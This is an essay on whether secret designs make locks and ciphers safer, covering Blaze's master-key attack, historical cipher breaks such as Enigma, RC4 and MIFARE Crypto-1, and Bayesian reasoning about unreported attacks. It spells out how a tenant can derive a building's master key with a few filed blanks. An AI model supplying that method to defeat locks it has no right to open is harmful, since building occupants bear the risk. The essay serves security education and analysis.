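(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2,

or about N/2 when N is large. The table works this out for a 56-bit key, the length in the American standard cipher DES, and for a 128-bit key.

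| Key length | Possible keys | Average trials | Time at a billion trials a second | Time with a billion such machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 417 days | 0.04 seconds |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 5.4 × 10²¹ years | 5.4 trillion years |

The calculation fails if some keys are more likely than others. Kerckhoffs wanted keys that officers could remember, and his examples include the place names Orléans and Champigny. There are about 5.4 trillion possible keys of nine random letters, but an enemy who expects a place name and has a list of 40,000 would need only about 20,000 trials on average.

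A secret key also fails to protect a message if the design allows a shortcut. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another throughout the message, has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. That is over 300 times as many as an 80-bit key allows. Yet Kerckhoffs showed how to solve such a cipher with pencil and paper. The most common symbol probably stands for E, and each letter found helps to identify the next. The number of keys sets only an upper limit on the attacker's work, and an attacker who can work out the key piece by piece needs to do far less.

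### Finding a master key one pin at a time

Blaze (2002), in *Cryptology and Physical Security*, showed how a tenant with one ordinary key can work out the master key for the whole building. In most master-keyed pin tumbler locks, some or all of the pin stacks have two joints instead of one. In those stacks, the tenant's key aligns one joint with the edge of the plug, and the master key aligns the other.

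A lock with P pins and D possible depths for each cut has D^P possible keys, or 100,000 with five pins and ten depths. But each pin stack in a master-keyed lock works independently, so the lock also opens with any key that matches the tenant's cuts at some positions and the master's at the rest. If the tenant's key is 11111 and the master is 44444, then 41111 and 14141 work too, as do 28 other mixtures.

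The tenant copies his own key onto a blank but changes the cut at the first position. He tries each of the nine other depths there. If one of them turns the lock, it is the master's depth at that position; if none does, the master has the same cut as his own key. He then does the same for the next position. In the worst case he needs

P × (D − 1) = 5 × 9 = 45 trials.

A sixth pin would raise the number of possible keys to a million but the number of trials only to 54.

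The tenant can start with the shallowest cut and file the same blank deeper after each trial, so he needs only one blank for each position. Blaze put the cost at under two dollars. With the owners' permission, Blaze tried the attack on master-keyed systems using locks from five manufacturers and found the top master key every time, usually in a few minutes. In the Associated Press's *Now everybody knows* (2003), the lock expert Marc Weber Tobias says he gave a local 15-year-old the instructions, a file and some blanks, and that the boy had a master key in 15 minutes.

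Unlike picking, the tenant's method takes no special skill and would work on a perfectly made lock. Blaze notes that cryptographers would immediately reject a cipher that let an attacker test each bit of the key separately. An attacker could find a 128-bit key for such a cipher in at most 128 trials.

### A key that the whole building shares

A master key is still a key in form, because it is a set of cut depths that a locksmith can change by fitting new pins. But the consequences of exposing it are closer to those of exposing a secret design, because every lock in the system accepts the same master cuts. Blaze warns that once somebody has copied the key, the owner must rekey every lock and may have to issue new keys to everyone. The old locks stay exposed until the work is done. If a locksmith takes 15 minutes to rekey a lock, dealing with a lost master key in a building with 500 doors takes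 125 hours, compared with 15 minutes for a lost office key.

A master-key system also has the fault Kerckhoffs found in codebooks, because too many people have access to the secret. The lock on every tenant's door contains the master cuts. Tenants can even find the master without filing any keys. In one standard scheme, no tenant's key has the same cut as the master at any position, so people who compare enough keys can see which depth is missing at each position. Blaze heard from several correspondents that engineering students do this. The former locksmith Darlington (2003), in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, recalls working out a hotel's master code from four or five other keys during a locksmiths' convention in Las Vegas.

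A master key resembles a design only in part. Replacing it does not require a new kind of lock, and losing it does no harm to the building next door. Still, whether something is a good secret depends on how many people rely on it and how hard it is to replace, not on whether people call it a key. The same is true of less obvious secrets, such as a set of hidden test questions for AI systems.

Some changes to the lock make the attack harder. In a master-ring lock, the pins must either all line up for the tenant's key or all line up for the master, so mixed keys fail and the attacker learns nothing from trying them. But someone who takes such a lock apart can decode it more easily. A locksmith can also add a false joint to each pin stack. With five pins, this leaves the attacker with 2⁵ = 32 candidates for the master key, but it reduces the number of different keys available for tenants.

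### How locksmiths received the paper

Blaze circulated his findings privately to the lock trade, the police and security specialists in the autumn of 2002. After a draft leaked onto the internet, his employer, AT&T, alerted police forces across the United States. The New York Times reported the story on 23 January 2003 in *Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003), which quotes Blaze as saying that nobody can warn "the good guys without also alerting the bad guys".

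Lloyd Seliber, who taught master-key classes for the lockmaker Schlage, told Schwartz that the weakness was 150 years old and that he taught the technique himself. The trade magazine Locksmith Ledger's *The Case Against Master Keying* says that the industry had known the shortcut "for a long time", and calls it disturbing that AT&T might make it public. Tobias answered that security managers had not known about it.

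Blaze (2003) writes in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that he received many angry letters from locksmiths, most of which complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. He called the two complaints self-cancelling. But they are consistent if "everyone" means locksmiths, since a method can be well known within the trade and still be dangerous if students and office workers learn it.

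That reading does not help the locksmiths much. Seliber estimated to the Associated Press that about 20,000 people a year learned the technique in courses run by lock companies, the military and the police. At that rate, 200,000 people would learn it in a decade, and it is hard to trust that many people with a secret. Others had discovered it themselves. Blaze traced a similar method to a message on a private mailing list in 1987, and he told Schwartz that several people had recognised part of it from making master keys to their college dormitories.

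Some in the trade defended the silence on other grounds. In a mailing-list post on *Master Key Copying Revealed*, Sassaman (2003) reported a prevailing opinion in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. Though a locksmith may well know more about burglary than a landlord, the landlord knows what is behind the doors and who has held keys to them. He cannot weigh the convenience of a master key against a risk nobody has mentioned to him.

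Blaze heard that the industry had known of the weakness for over fifty years without warning its customers. He argued that better designs, such as the master ring, had died out because buyers did not know why they needed them. Seliber's experience suggests that ignorance was only part of the reason. He told Schwartz that patented systems, whose blanks are harder to buy, add only 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of each door, but that builders were often told to choose the cheaper option. Tobias expected most owners to keep their locks after the news because they had had no trouble so far.

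## How secret designs become known

The master-key method was hard to keep secret because thousands of people learned it in class. Cipher makers told far fewer people how their designs worked, usually under non-disclosure agreements, but many of these designs also became known. Outsiders deduced them from intercepted messages, got them from insiders, pieced them together from incomplete documents, or worked them out by taking products apart. The usual argument against relying on a secret design depends on the assumption that a widely used design will not stay secret. The evidence for this is strong for products on open sale and weaker for equipment that its owners keep under guard.

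### The Lorenz machine

In mid-1941 British operators began to intercept German army teleprinter messages on a radio link between Athens and Vienna. The messages were enciphered by a Lorenz company machine that the codebreakers at Bletchley Park called Tunny. The codebreakers did not see the machine until shortly before the Allied victory in 1945, but by then they had been reading its messages for years, because the mathematician William Tutte and his colleagues had worked out its structure from one operator's mistake.

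A teleprinter represents each letter as five bits. The Lorenz machine combined each bit with a bit of keystream, c = p ⊕ k, as a TETRA radio does. If an operator sends two messages with the same keystream, a codebreaker can combine the two ciphertexts and the keystream cancels out:

(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The codebreaker then guesses a word in one message and checks whether the other becomes readable at the same place. In *FISH and I*, Tutte gives the example of guessing LONDON in one message and finding IMPENE in the other. If the second message continues as IMPENETRABILITY, the extra letters reveal more of the first.

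One day two messages of about 4,000 letters each arrived with the same indicator, a group of 12 letters that told the receiver how to set the machine. Both contained the same text, with different spacing and punctuation. Colonel John Tiltman read both and so recovered about 4,000 letters of keystream. Three months later nobody had worked out what kind of machine produced it, and the head of the research section gave Tutte a copy.

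Tutte wrote out the first of the five streams of bits in rows, looking for patterns that recurred from one row to the next. He based the row length on the indicators, in which 11 letters seemed to take 25 values each and the last only 23. He tried 23 × 25 = 575, doubting it would work but thinking it best to seem busy. The repeats appeared along a diagonal because the pattern came one place earlier in each row, so he tried rows of 574. Rows of 41, a prime factor of 574, worked even better. The stream was the sum of two others, one from a 41-position wheel that moved at every letter and the other from a 43-position wheel that sometimes stood still. The rest of the section joined in and found 12 wheels in all, two for each stream and two more that controlled the stopping and starting.

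Tutte was lucky to notice the diagonal, but he would have succeeded without it, because he would have gone on to the other streams and his rows of 575 would have worked on the fifth, which used a wheel with 23 positions. His success did depend on the Germans' mistakes. He thought they would have got away with either the long repeated message or their poorly chosen wheel patterns, but not both. When Bletchley recovered another 1,000 letters of keystream early in 1942, the Germans had improved the patterns and his method failed.

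Even after they knew the design, Bletchley's codebreakers had to find the wheel patterns and settings before they could read the messages. This took new statistical methods and eventually Colossus, a pioneering electronic computer. They also worked out the design of Sturgeon, the German air force's teleprinter cipher, but Tutte says they never thought of a way to use that knowledge to read its messages.

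### Enigma and the expired keys

The Enigma machine enciphered letters by sending an electric current through rotating drums with tangled internal wiring. Its makers sold a commercial version. Rejewski recounts in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* that the Polish Cipher Bureau took an interest around the end of 1927, when a German firm insisted so urgently on the return of a misdirected parcel that customs officers in Warsaw became suspicious. The bureau examined the Enigma inside over a weekend, repacked it, and later bought another legally.

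The German army's version of Enigma had different wiring and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. The wiring was part of the design, because it was the same in every military machine, and there were perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 of them during the war. The drum positions and plugboard connections were the key. The Germans believed that an enemy who captured a machine still couldn't read messages without the key, so they were at least trying to meet Kerckhoffs's second requirement.

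Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the bureau, recovered the wiring without capturing a machine. German operators chose three letters for each message and enciphered them twice at a setting common to the whole day, so the first and fourth letters of the ciphertext stood for the same letter. Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three messages that begin dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. Their first and fourth letters link d to v, v to p, and p to f. About 80 messages from one day were usually enough to complete such chains for the whole alphabet. From the chains, and from the operators' fondness for choices such as aaa, Rejewski worked out how the machine rearranged the alphabet at each of the first six letters. The first rearrangement, A, satisfies

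A = S P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ S⁻¹.

Here S is the plugboard, N the wiring of the right-hand drum, P a turn of one step, and Q everything the current passes through beyond that drum. The symbol ⁻¹ means the reverse of an operation. The other five equations are similar, so Rejewski had six equations in three unknowns (S, N and Q) and did not know whether they could be solved.

In December 1932, French intelligence passed the Polish cryptologist Marian Rejewski tables of German Enigma keys for September and October. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, whose job in the German signal service included destroying expired keys, had sold them to the French. The tables listed the plugboard connections, so Rejewski could remove that unknown from his equations and solve for the wiring of the right-hand drum. Tuma (2003) notes that the two months fell in different quarters of the year. This helped because the Germans changed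 the order of the drums from time to time, so each drum eventually stood on the right, where Rejewski's method could find its wiring.

Without the French tables of old keys, Rejewski would have needed two days on which the drums had the same or similar settings. With 105,456 possible settings, he expected such a pair within several hundred days. According to the encyclopaedia article *Marian Rejewski*, the mathematician John Lawrence estimated in 2005 that it would have taken four years to have a reasonable chance of success. Rejewski called the French material decisive. The keys exposed a design that the Germans went on using for years, although old keys are supposed to be harmless once the messages sent under them no longer matter.

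### The RC4 leak

Ron Rivest designed the cipher RC4 in 1987. His company, RSA Data Security, treated it as a trade secret and licensed it under non-disclosure agreements. Apple, Lotus and Microsoft all used it in products. On 13 September 1994, an anonymous user posted source code for RC4 to an internet newsgroup and claimed to have tested it against RSA's own software (An0nYm0Us UsEr, 1994, *RC4 ?*). Any licensee could check this by running both programs with the same key and comparing the output. *Non-PK encryption not vulnerable via low key length?!* (Haugh, 1995) quotes a correspondent who had heard, partly from comments by RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, that the code was "the real thing".

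The RC4 code was only a few lines long. It keeps a table of the numbers 0 to 255, in an order scrambled by the key, and two counters, i and j. To produce each byte of keystream, it adds 1 to i, adds the i-th entry to j, and swaps the i-th and j-th entries. It then adds those two entries and outputs the entry at the resulting position. All sums wrap around to 0 at 256.

It is unclear how the poster got the code. King (1994) reported in *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat* that someone had apparently broken a non-disclosure agreement. Sterndark (1994), who reposted the code with mock outrage, said it came from reverse engineering, which means working out a design from a finished product or its behaviour. A company that sells software to the public has to guard against both.

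Bidzos told King that the disclosure did not compromise systems in use. He was right by Kerckhoffs's standard, because nobody could read a customer's messages merely by knowing how RC4 worked. The leak may have helped the company. Some users had suspected that RC4 contained a hidden trapdoor, which they could not check while the design was secret, and some had switched to a cipher with a published design. Bidzos said that people could now see there was no trapdoor.

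RC4 shows that a secret design can be fairly good. In *The (in)security of proprietary cryptography*, Verdult (2015) still judged it much more secure than most proprietary ciphers when used correctly, but using it correctly proved difficult. WEP, a 1999 protocol for protecting wireless networks, loaded keys into RC4 in a way that let an eavesdropper recover them. Researchers published that attack in 2001, and later versions took five seconds on an ordinary computer. RC4's own weaknesses also became more serious over time, and in 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force prohibited its use in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

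### The ciphers in GSM phones

GSM, the mobile phone standard whose networks opened in 1991, had two secret ciphers with 64-bit keys. Phones used A5/1 mainly in Europe, and the weaker A5/2 where export rules barred A5/1. In June 1994 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson posted an approximate description of A5/1 to a newsgroup, which gave cryptographers something to study.

A5/1 has three registers, rows of 19, 22 and 23 bits that shift one place at a time. At every step it compares one bit from each register and moves only the registers whose bits match the majority. It then combines the bits at the ends of the registers into one bit of keystream. This irregular movement is the main protection, because if all the registers moved at every step, each bit of keystream would be a sum of key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations. By 1997, working from the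 outline, a cryptanalyst had published an attack that required solving about 2⁴¹ linear equations, far less work than trying 2⁶⁴ keys.

In 1999 Marc Briceno extracted the exact design of both ciphers from a phone. A5/2 turned out to have a fourth register, of 17 bits, that controls which of the other three move. As Verdult points out, this made the cipher more complicated but much easier to attack. An attacker can guess the fourth register's contents in at most 2¹⁷ = 131,072 attempts. Each guess determines when the other registers move, leaving only equations that a computer can solve quickly. Cryptographers broke A5/2 within months of Briceno's work.

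In 2005, researchers worked out the secret cipher in a Texas Instruments chip that stops thieves from hot-wiring cars. They started from a rough published schematic, then sent the chip numbers they chose and used its replies to fill in the rest of the cipher. Its cryptographic key had only 40 bits. The team recovered the key for its own Ford and started the car without the chip.

### Crypto-1, read from photographs

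By 2008 the Dutch company NXP had sold over a billion MIFARE Classic cards, which opened doors in office buildings and paid fares on London's public transport. The cards used a cipher called Crypto-1 with a 48-bit key. In *Secret Algorithms in Hardware*, Nohl (2008) quotes the company's claims of "approved authentication" and "advanced security levels". The cipher was a circuit on the chip, with no software version that anyone could disassemble, and its makers had kept it secret for 14 years.

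Karsten Nohl and two members of a Berlin hackers' club, Starbug and Henryk Plötz, announced at a conference on 28 December 2007 that they had recovered the Mifare cipher, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). They dissolved a card in acetone for about half an hour, leaving a bare chip of roughly one square millimetre. They polished away its six layers with very fine sandpaper or an emulsion and photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope. Nohl, Evans and colleagues report in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that the chip has several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types. Once the team had identified one gate of a type, software found the others in under ten minutes.

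The researchers needed to understand only part of the chip. A cipher with a 48-bit key had to include a 48-bit register and some XOR (⊕) gates, and they found both in one corner. Tracing the wires between the gates took a lot of manual work and led to mistakes, which they caught with repeated checks and statistical tests. The photographs did not show the order in which the key and the card's identity number entered the register, so they altered both slightly and noted which combinations a card still accepted.

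The cipher was weak even for its key length. An array of 64 programmable chips could try all 2⁴⁸ keys in under 50 minutes. Each card also chose a random number to prevent attackers from reusing recorded exchanges, but the generator restarted from the same state whenever the card received power and repeated itself every 0.6 seconds. By controlling the timing, the team could get the same number every time. An attacker could then calculate a large table in advance and look up a card's key in minutes.

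A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen that included Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult recovered Crypto-1 in 2008 without cutting up a chip. They studied how cards and readers communicate, using a device that imitates a card. Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* describes the device as essential to the work. They also found better attacks. Crypto-1 computes each bit of keystream from 20 bits of its register, all in odd-numbered positions, so an attacker can work on the odd and even halves almost separately. Two searches of 2²⁴ take about 34 million steps in total, compared with 281 trillion for a single search of 2⁴⁸. Blaze's tenant could find the master key one pin at a time because the pins, too, could be worked on separately. Nohl (2008) listed an attack that needed 30 seconds on an ordinary PC and would work even if the random numbers were good.

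### Two lawsuits over publication

In March 2008, Radboud University warned NXP and the Dutch government about flaws in an NXP chip. The university planned to publish its results that October, and NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the paper. The court refused in July, citing freedom of expression. It held that any damage would come mainly from the flaws in the chip, which NXP had made and sold, not from the researchers' account of them. The paper appeared in October as planned.

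Five years later Garcia, Verdult and a colleague, Barış Ege, lost a similar case in London. They had studied Megamos Crypto, a secret cipher used to immobilise a car unless the right chip is in the ignition key. Verdult writes that it and one other cipher protected almost all cars recently sold in Europe. The chip stores its 96-bit secret key in blocks that an attacker can overwrite one at a time, which reduced the work for one of their attacks to about 200,000 authentication attempts. They told the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present the paper. In June 2013 the High Court granted Volkswagen and the defence company Thales an injunction until a full trial. The paper came out in August 2015 after the parties agreed to remove one sentence.

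Part of the difference is probably due to how each team learned the design. The Radboud group worked out Crypto-1 from cards and readers. The Megamos researchers took the algorithm from the software of Tango Programmer, a tool for making car keys on sale since 2009. The judge thought it likely that the tool's makers had got the algorithm improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. He also gave great weight to the security of millions of cars.

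The injunction could not make the cipher secret again. Anyone could still buy Tango Programmer and extract the algorithm as the researchers had. But it did withhold their analysis, which had taken considerable skill, and so probably protected some owners from thieves who could have followed the analysis but not done it themselves. For two more years, it also kept owners and insurers from learning that the immobiliser was weak.

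### How long the secrets lasted

The table starts from Verdult's survey of secret and proprietary ciphers and adds dates of introduction where the survey has none. The last column gives the time between exposure and a practical attack.

| Cipher and use | Introduced | Exposed | Route | Key length in bits | Time to a practical break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeeLoq, car and garage remotes | 1980s | 2006 | Appeared online | 64 | 2 years |
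| RC4, software | 1987 | 1994 | Anonymous posting | 40 to 2,048 | 7 years in WEP, about 20 elsewhere |
| A5/1, GSM phones | 1991 | 1994 (outline), 1999 (exact) | Partial documents, then a phone | 64 | 6 years from the outline |
| A5/2, GSM phones | Early 1990s | 1999 | Reverse engineering of a phone | 64 | Months |
| COMP128, GSM SIM cards | 1991 | 1998 | Partial documents and tests on cards | 128 | Same year |
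| DECT Standard Cipher, cordless phones | Early 1990s | 2010 | Reverse engineering | 64 | Same paper |
| Skipjack, US government "Clipper" chip | 1993 | 1998 | Declassified | 80 | None known |
| Crypto-1, MIFARE Classic cards | 1994 | 2007–08 | Photographs of the chip | 48 | Months |
| DST, car keys | 1990s | 2005 | Rough schematic and tests on chips | 40 | Same paper |
| Megamos Crypto, car keys | 1990s | 2009 | Inside a key-making tool | 96 | About 3 years |
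| CSS, DVDs | 1996 | 1999 | Disassembly of player software | 40 | Weeks |

The table includes only ciphers that became public, because outsiders cannot list all the designs that stayed secret. The US National Security Agency, for example, has never published its Suite A family of ciphers. The table therefore cannot show what share of secret designs remain secret, or for how long. It is also biased towards weak ciphers, since researchers get more attention for breaking a cipher than for failing to break one, and Verdult was writing a thesis on the insecurity of proprietary ciphers.

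In nearly every successful case, the attackers could buy or download the product and study it for as long as they liked. The exception is Skipjack, which the National Security Agency distributed only inside a closed chip that few people bought, and which became public because the government declassified it. A maker of a mass-market product should therefore expect its design to become known. An agency that issues a few guarded machines has a better chance of keeping its design secret, though somebody like Tutte may still deduce it from the traffic.

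Skipjack and RC4, both designed by experienced cryptographers, were also the two ciphers that best withstood exposure. Most of the others were broken within three years of being exposed. COMP128 was broken in the same year it was exposed, despite its 128-bit key, so a buyer who knew only that a cipher was secret and had a long key could not have told whether it would withstand exposure.

### What the secrecy was worth

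Secrecy did protect some of these products for a long time. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that could search all 2⁵⁶ keys of the DES cipher in about nine days. Crypto-1's 48-bit key has 256 times fewer possibilities, so a comparable machine could have searched them all in less than an hour if the cipher had been published. Nohl and colleagues acknowledge that the cards' security in practice had rested mainly on the belief that the cipher was secret. That belief seems to have protected them for roughly nine more years. The DECT cipher, TETRA's TEA1 and GEA-1, a cipher for mobile data, lasted even longer. Future designs may not last as long if AI systems become good at reconstructing them from compiled programs.

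This may have been a reasonable trade-off for NXP. A MIFARE Classic chip cost about half a euro in small quantities, and cards with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much. Saving even 20 cents on each of a billion cards comes to 200 million euros. A thief who clones a bus ticket gains only a few fares, so many transport companies might have accepted the risk if they had understood it.

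Relying on a secret design worked out worse for customers who used the same card to control entry to buildings. Nohl granted that obscurity adds security in the short run, but said that the lack of outside review does harm later. Once Crypto-1 became public, these customers had to replace their cards, and often the readers too, to restore the old level of protection, because an attacker could find new keys as quickly as the old ones. The Dutch government, by contrast, was still planning a national transport card based on the chip when the news broke, so it had time to reconsider.

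## What it proves that nobody has reported an attack

At the start of 2007, NXP could truthfully have told customers that nobody had published an attack on Crypto-1 since its introduction in 1994. The cipher was just as weak then as it was a year later, when researchers could find a card's key in minutes. Makers of locks, ciphers and software often present a lack of published attacks as evidence of strength. The value of that evidence depends on who was looking for flaws and whether they would have reported them.

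### The argument from silence

A maker who points out that nobody has broken the product is relying on a longer argument:

1. Before anyone tested it, the design had a reasonable chance of being sound.
2. If it had a serious flaw, somebody would probably have found it by now.
3. Anyone who found a flaw would probably have reported it.
4. Nobody has reported a flaw.
5. The design is therefore probably sound.

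Advertisements usually contain only the fourth premise, which is also true of any product that nobody has examined.

Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the silence is worth. Let f be the probability, before any testing, that the design has a serious flaw. Let q be the probability that scrutiny would have found and reported the flaw by now if there is one. Scrutiny here means skilled attempts to break a design by people who would report success. A flawed design produces silence with probability 1 − q. A sound design always produces it, if mistaken reports are rare enough to ignore. Silence can therefore come from a flawed design, with probability f(1 − q), or from a sound one, with probability 1 − f. The chance that it came from a flawed one is

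P(flaw given silence) = f(1 − q) / (f(1 − q) + 1 − f).

Suppose f is 0.7, so 700 of 1,000 new designs have a serious flaw and 300 do not. The table shows what happens to them under three levels of scrutiny. All values of f and q are illustrative.

| Who has examined the design | q | Flaws reported | Flawed designs still silent | Sound designs | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
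| Few people, because it is secret | 0.2 | 140 | 560 | 300 | 65% |
| A private panel of experts | 0.6 | 420 | 280 | 300 | 48% |
| Many experts, who attacked it in public | 0.9 | 630 | 70 | 300 | 19% |

For the secret design, years without a reported attack lower the chance of a flaw only from 70 to 65 per cent. A published design that nobody reads also has a q of about 0.2, so a lack of reported attacks is no stronger evidence that it is sound. TETRA's published protocol may have gone unread for 25 years.

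The formula is easier to use with odds. Silence multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − q, whatever they were before. The odds here start at 7 to 3, so a buyer who wants the chance of a flaw to be below 5 per cent needs q to be about 98 per cent.

The starting value, f, matters as much as the scrutiny. If an experienced team makes a serious mistake in only one design out of ten, f is 0.1, and a secret design from that team with no reported attacks has an 8 per cent chance of a flaw, compared with 19 per cent for the heavily attacked design in the table. But nearly all the buyer's confidence in the secret design comes from the team's record, since the lack of reported attacks lowered the chance of a flaw only from 10 per cent to 8.

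### How 69 published designs fared

One set of real designs allows a rough check on these numbers. In 2017 the US standards institute NIST posted 69 proposals for encryption and signature systems meant to resist quantum computers, and invited everyone to attack them. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many were broken, meaning that the proposal's smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key.

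Cryptanalysts broke 21 of the 69 in the first round, which lasted about a year, and 12 of the remaining 48 by November 2023. So f is 33/69, or 48 per cent, and q for a year of public attack is 21/33, or 64 per cent. A proposal that was unbroken after the first year still had a 25 per cent chance (12 in 48) of having a flaw that somebody later found. Bernstein had set out to test the hypothesis that at least 90 per cent of such survivors would be secure, and the reasoning he gave for it was "Come on, how long does attack development take?"

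His strict definition of a break includes attacks that have only been estimated. Of the 12 later breaks, cryptanalysts had demonstrated six. The rest were estimates, some of around 2⁹⁷ operations, which nobody could carry out in practice. A buyer who cares only about practical attacks might therefore count six failures out of 48.

On the other hand, f may be too low and q too high. If cryptanalysts break six more of the 36 unbroken proposals, f will rise to 57 per cent and q will fall to 54 per cent, and a proposal that survived the first year will have had a 38 per cent chance of being flawed. Bernstein repeatedly warns that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

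This test also drew unusually many participants. The designs were public, the winners would become standards, and cryptographers could publish any attack under their own names. A q of 64 per cent after a year under these conditions suggests that a design may take many years to reach 0.9.

### Finders who say nothing

The assumption that people report the attacks they find is least reliable for the most valuable attacks, because thieves and intelligence services gain by keeping them secret.

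It helps to split q into two parts. Let d be the probability that somebody finds the flaw and r the probability that the finder reports it, so that q = d × r. If d is 0.9 but only half of finders report, q falls to 0.45, and the chance of a flaw after silence rises from 19 to 56 per cent. The owner also has a worse problem than that figure suggests. If there is a flaw that nobody has reported, the chance that somebody already knows about it is

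d(1 − r) / (1 − dr) = 0.45/0.55,

or 82 per cent. When thieves and spies make up most of the people studying a design, a long silence is compatible with regular use of the attack.

Honest finders can also stay silent, at least for a time. The Megamos researchers told the chip's maker of their findings in 2012, but the public could not read their paper until 2015. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had told the government of findings that affected the security of some current encryption systems. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026), which separates the official statements from the rumours, reports that the agency did not name the algorithms. American agencies said in a joint statement that the advances were not an immediate and comprehensive threat.

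If the companies were right, the lack of a published attack on those systems was misleading for some time before the announcement, even though the designs were presumably open to everyone. The companies may well have acted responsibly, since early publication could have exposed users who had no replacement ready. But coordinated disclosure always makes the public record least informative about the most recent discoveries. When a maker that has received a private report tells a customer that no attack has been published, it knows more than the customer does.

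### Flaws that reviewers cannot see yet

Some flaws escape honest and competent reviewers because finding them takes mathematics that they don't have. SIKE, one of the 69 proposals, had been public since 2017 when NIST advanced it to the fourth round of the competition in 2022. A few weeks later, two pairs of researchers independently published fast attacks, one of which broke a version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

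If one serious flaw in ten depends on an idea that nobody has had, q cannot exceed 0.9 however many people look, and in the worked example the chance of a flaw never falls below 19 per cent. One new idea can also break a whole family of designs. Bernstein notes that all four of the second-round proposals built on rank-based codes were broken together, so the earlier lack of reported attacks had not been independent evidence for the security of each.

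A lack of reported attacks can become weaker evidence of security when a new kind of reviewer arrives. According to 路老闆, on 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the type of mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. The attack has no practical use at present, because it needs a far larger and more stable quantum computer than any that exists and would take far too long even then. Anthropic nevertheless said that the result lowered long-term confidence in structured lattices. If AI systems can find attacks that human experts missed, the years in which only human experts looked count for less than they seemed to.

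### Is the choice of secrecy a bad sign?

So far the calculation has treated secrecy only as something that lowers q. A suspicious buyer might go further and take it as a sign that the maker has something to hide. Whether he is right depends on how often the makers of flawed and sound designs choose secrecy. The odds of a flaw change by the factor

P(secret given flawed) / P(secret given sound).

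If makers of flawed designs keep them secret 60 per cent of the time and makers of sound ones 40 per cent, secrecy multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1.5. A 70 per cent chance of a flaw (odds of 7 to 3) then becomes 78 per cent (3.5 to 1). If both groups choose secrecy equally often, the buyer learns nothing from that choice.

A maker can hide a flaw deliberately only if it knows about the flaw. That may have happened with TEA1, because people involved in the standard knew about its shortened key. Most makers of weak ciphers probably thought their ciphers were secure. Their secrecy could still be a bad sign if inexperienced designers are both more likely to make mistakes and less likely to see the point of outside review.

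Organisations also keep designs secret for many innocent reasons. RSA Data Security kept RC4 secret in order to sell licences. The National Security Agency classified Skipjack, then declassified it in June 1998 because it could not otherwise get a software version of Fortezza, its family of encryption products, according to Schneier (1998), in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*. Neither of the agency's decisions had anything to do with a known weakness.

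Secrecy is more suspicious when a maker would lose little by publishing. If its rivals publish their designs, customers ask to see them, and no licence income depends on secrecy, makers of good designs have little reason not to publish, so the firms that refuse will tend to be those with worse ones. Few markets for locks or ciphers have met these conditions. A buyer should therefore usually count secrecy only slightly against a product, and ask the maker for its reason before counting it more heavily.

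### Prizes for breaking a product

A maker who wants better evidence than a lack of reported attacks can offer money to anyone who breaks the product. The Bramah firm did this with its padlock, and software companies and AI developers now do it with bounty programmes. In the 1990s encryption companies made such offers so often that Bruce Schneier criticised the practice in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests" (*Crypto-Gram*, 1998). His main claim is that an unclaimed prize shows only that nobody won.

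An unclaimed prize is a special case of the absence of reported attacks, and its value as evidence again depends on q. Four features of the contest largely determine q, and the sponsor chooses most of them.

A contest's entrants may be few or unskilled. Schneier asks whether ten people who each work for 100 hours amount to 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. If each of ten people has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw and they work in different ways, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If they all try the same method, the chance may be no higher than 20 per cent.

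The information the sponsor gives entrants matters as much. Jaws Technologies published an encrypted file and offered a prize for the plaintext without explaining the algorithm. An entrant would have had to work out the design before looking for a flaw in it, and Schneier says that most academic cryptanalysts lack the skill or patience for reverse engineering. He gives the example of CMEA and ORYX, two ciphers for American mobile phones that cryptanalysts broke within months of disclosure. A prize offered on a secret design therefore mostly measures the effort needed to work out the design and find a flaw, while the buyer wants to know how strong the cipher is.

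Prizes seldom cover the time an attack takes. Schneier considered $125 an hour a conservative rate, and at that rate a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours, or two weeks' work. But the entrant gets nothing if there is no flaw, if somebody else finds it first, or if the sponsor refuses to pay. An entrant who estimates a one-in-five chance of winning should therefore spend no more than 16 hours on it. A million-dollar prize would attract serious attention, but few companies could afford to offer one.

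The sponsor also decides what counts as success. In the mid-1980s the designers of the FEAL cipher published a ciphertext and offered a prize for the plaintext. Nobody claimed the prize, but cryptanalysts later broke FEAL repeatedly by several methods. Many of the best attacks on a cipher need more than one intercepted message, such as many plaintexts with their ciphertexts. A real enemy might obtain these, but a contest that supplies a single ciphertext excludes such attacks.

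A skilled entrant who succeeds may not claim the money. A reply to the essay, posted to the cypherpunks mailing list in December 1998, pointed out that someone who breaks a product during a contest may gain much more by waiting until customers are using it. If these problems together reduce q to 0.05, an unclaimed prize lowers the chance of a flaw only from 70 per cent to 69 per cent.

### The DES and RSA challenges

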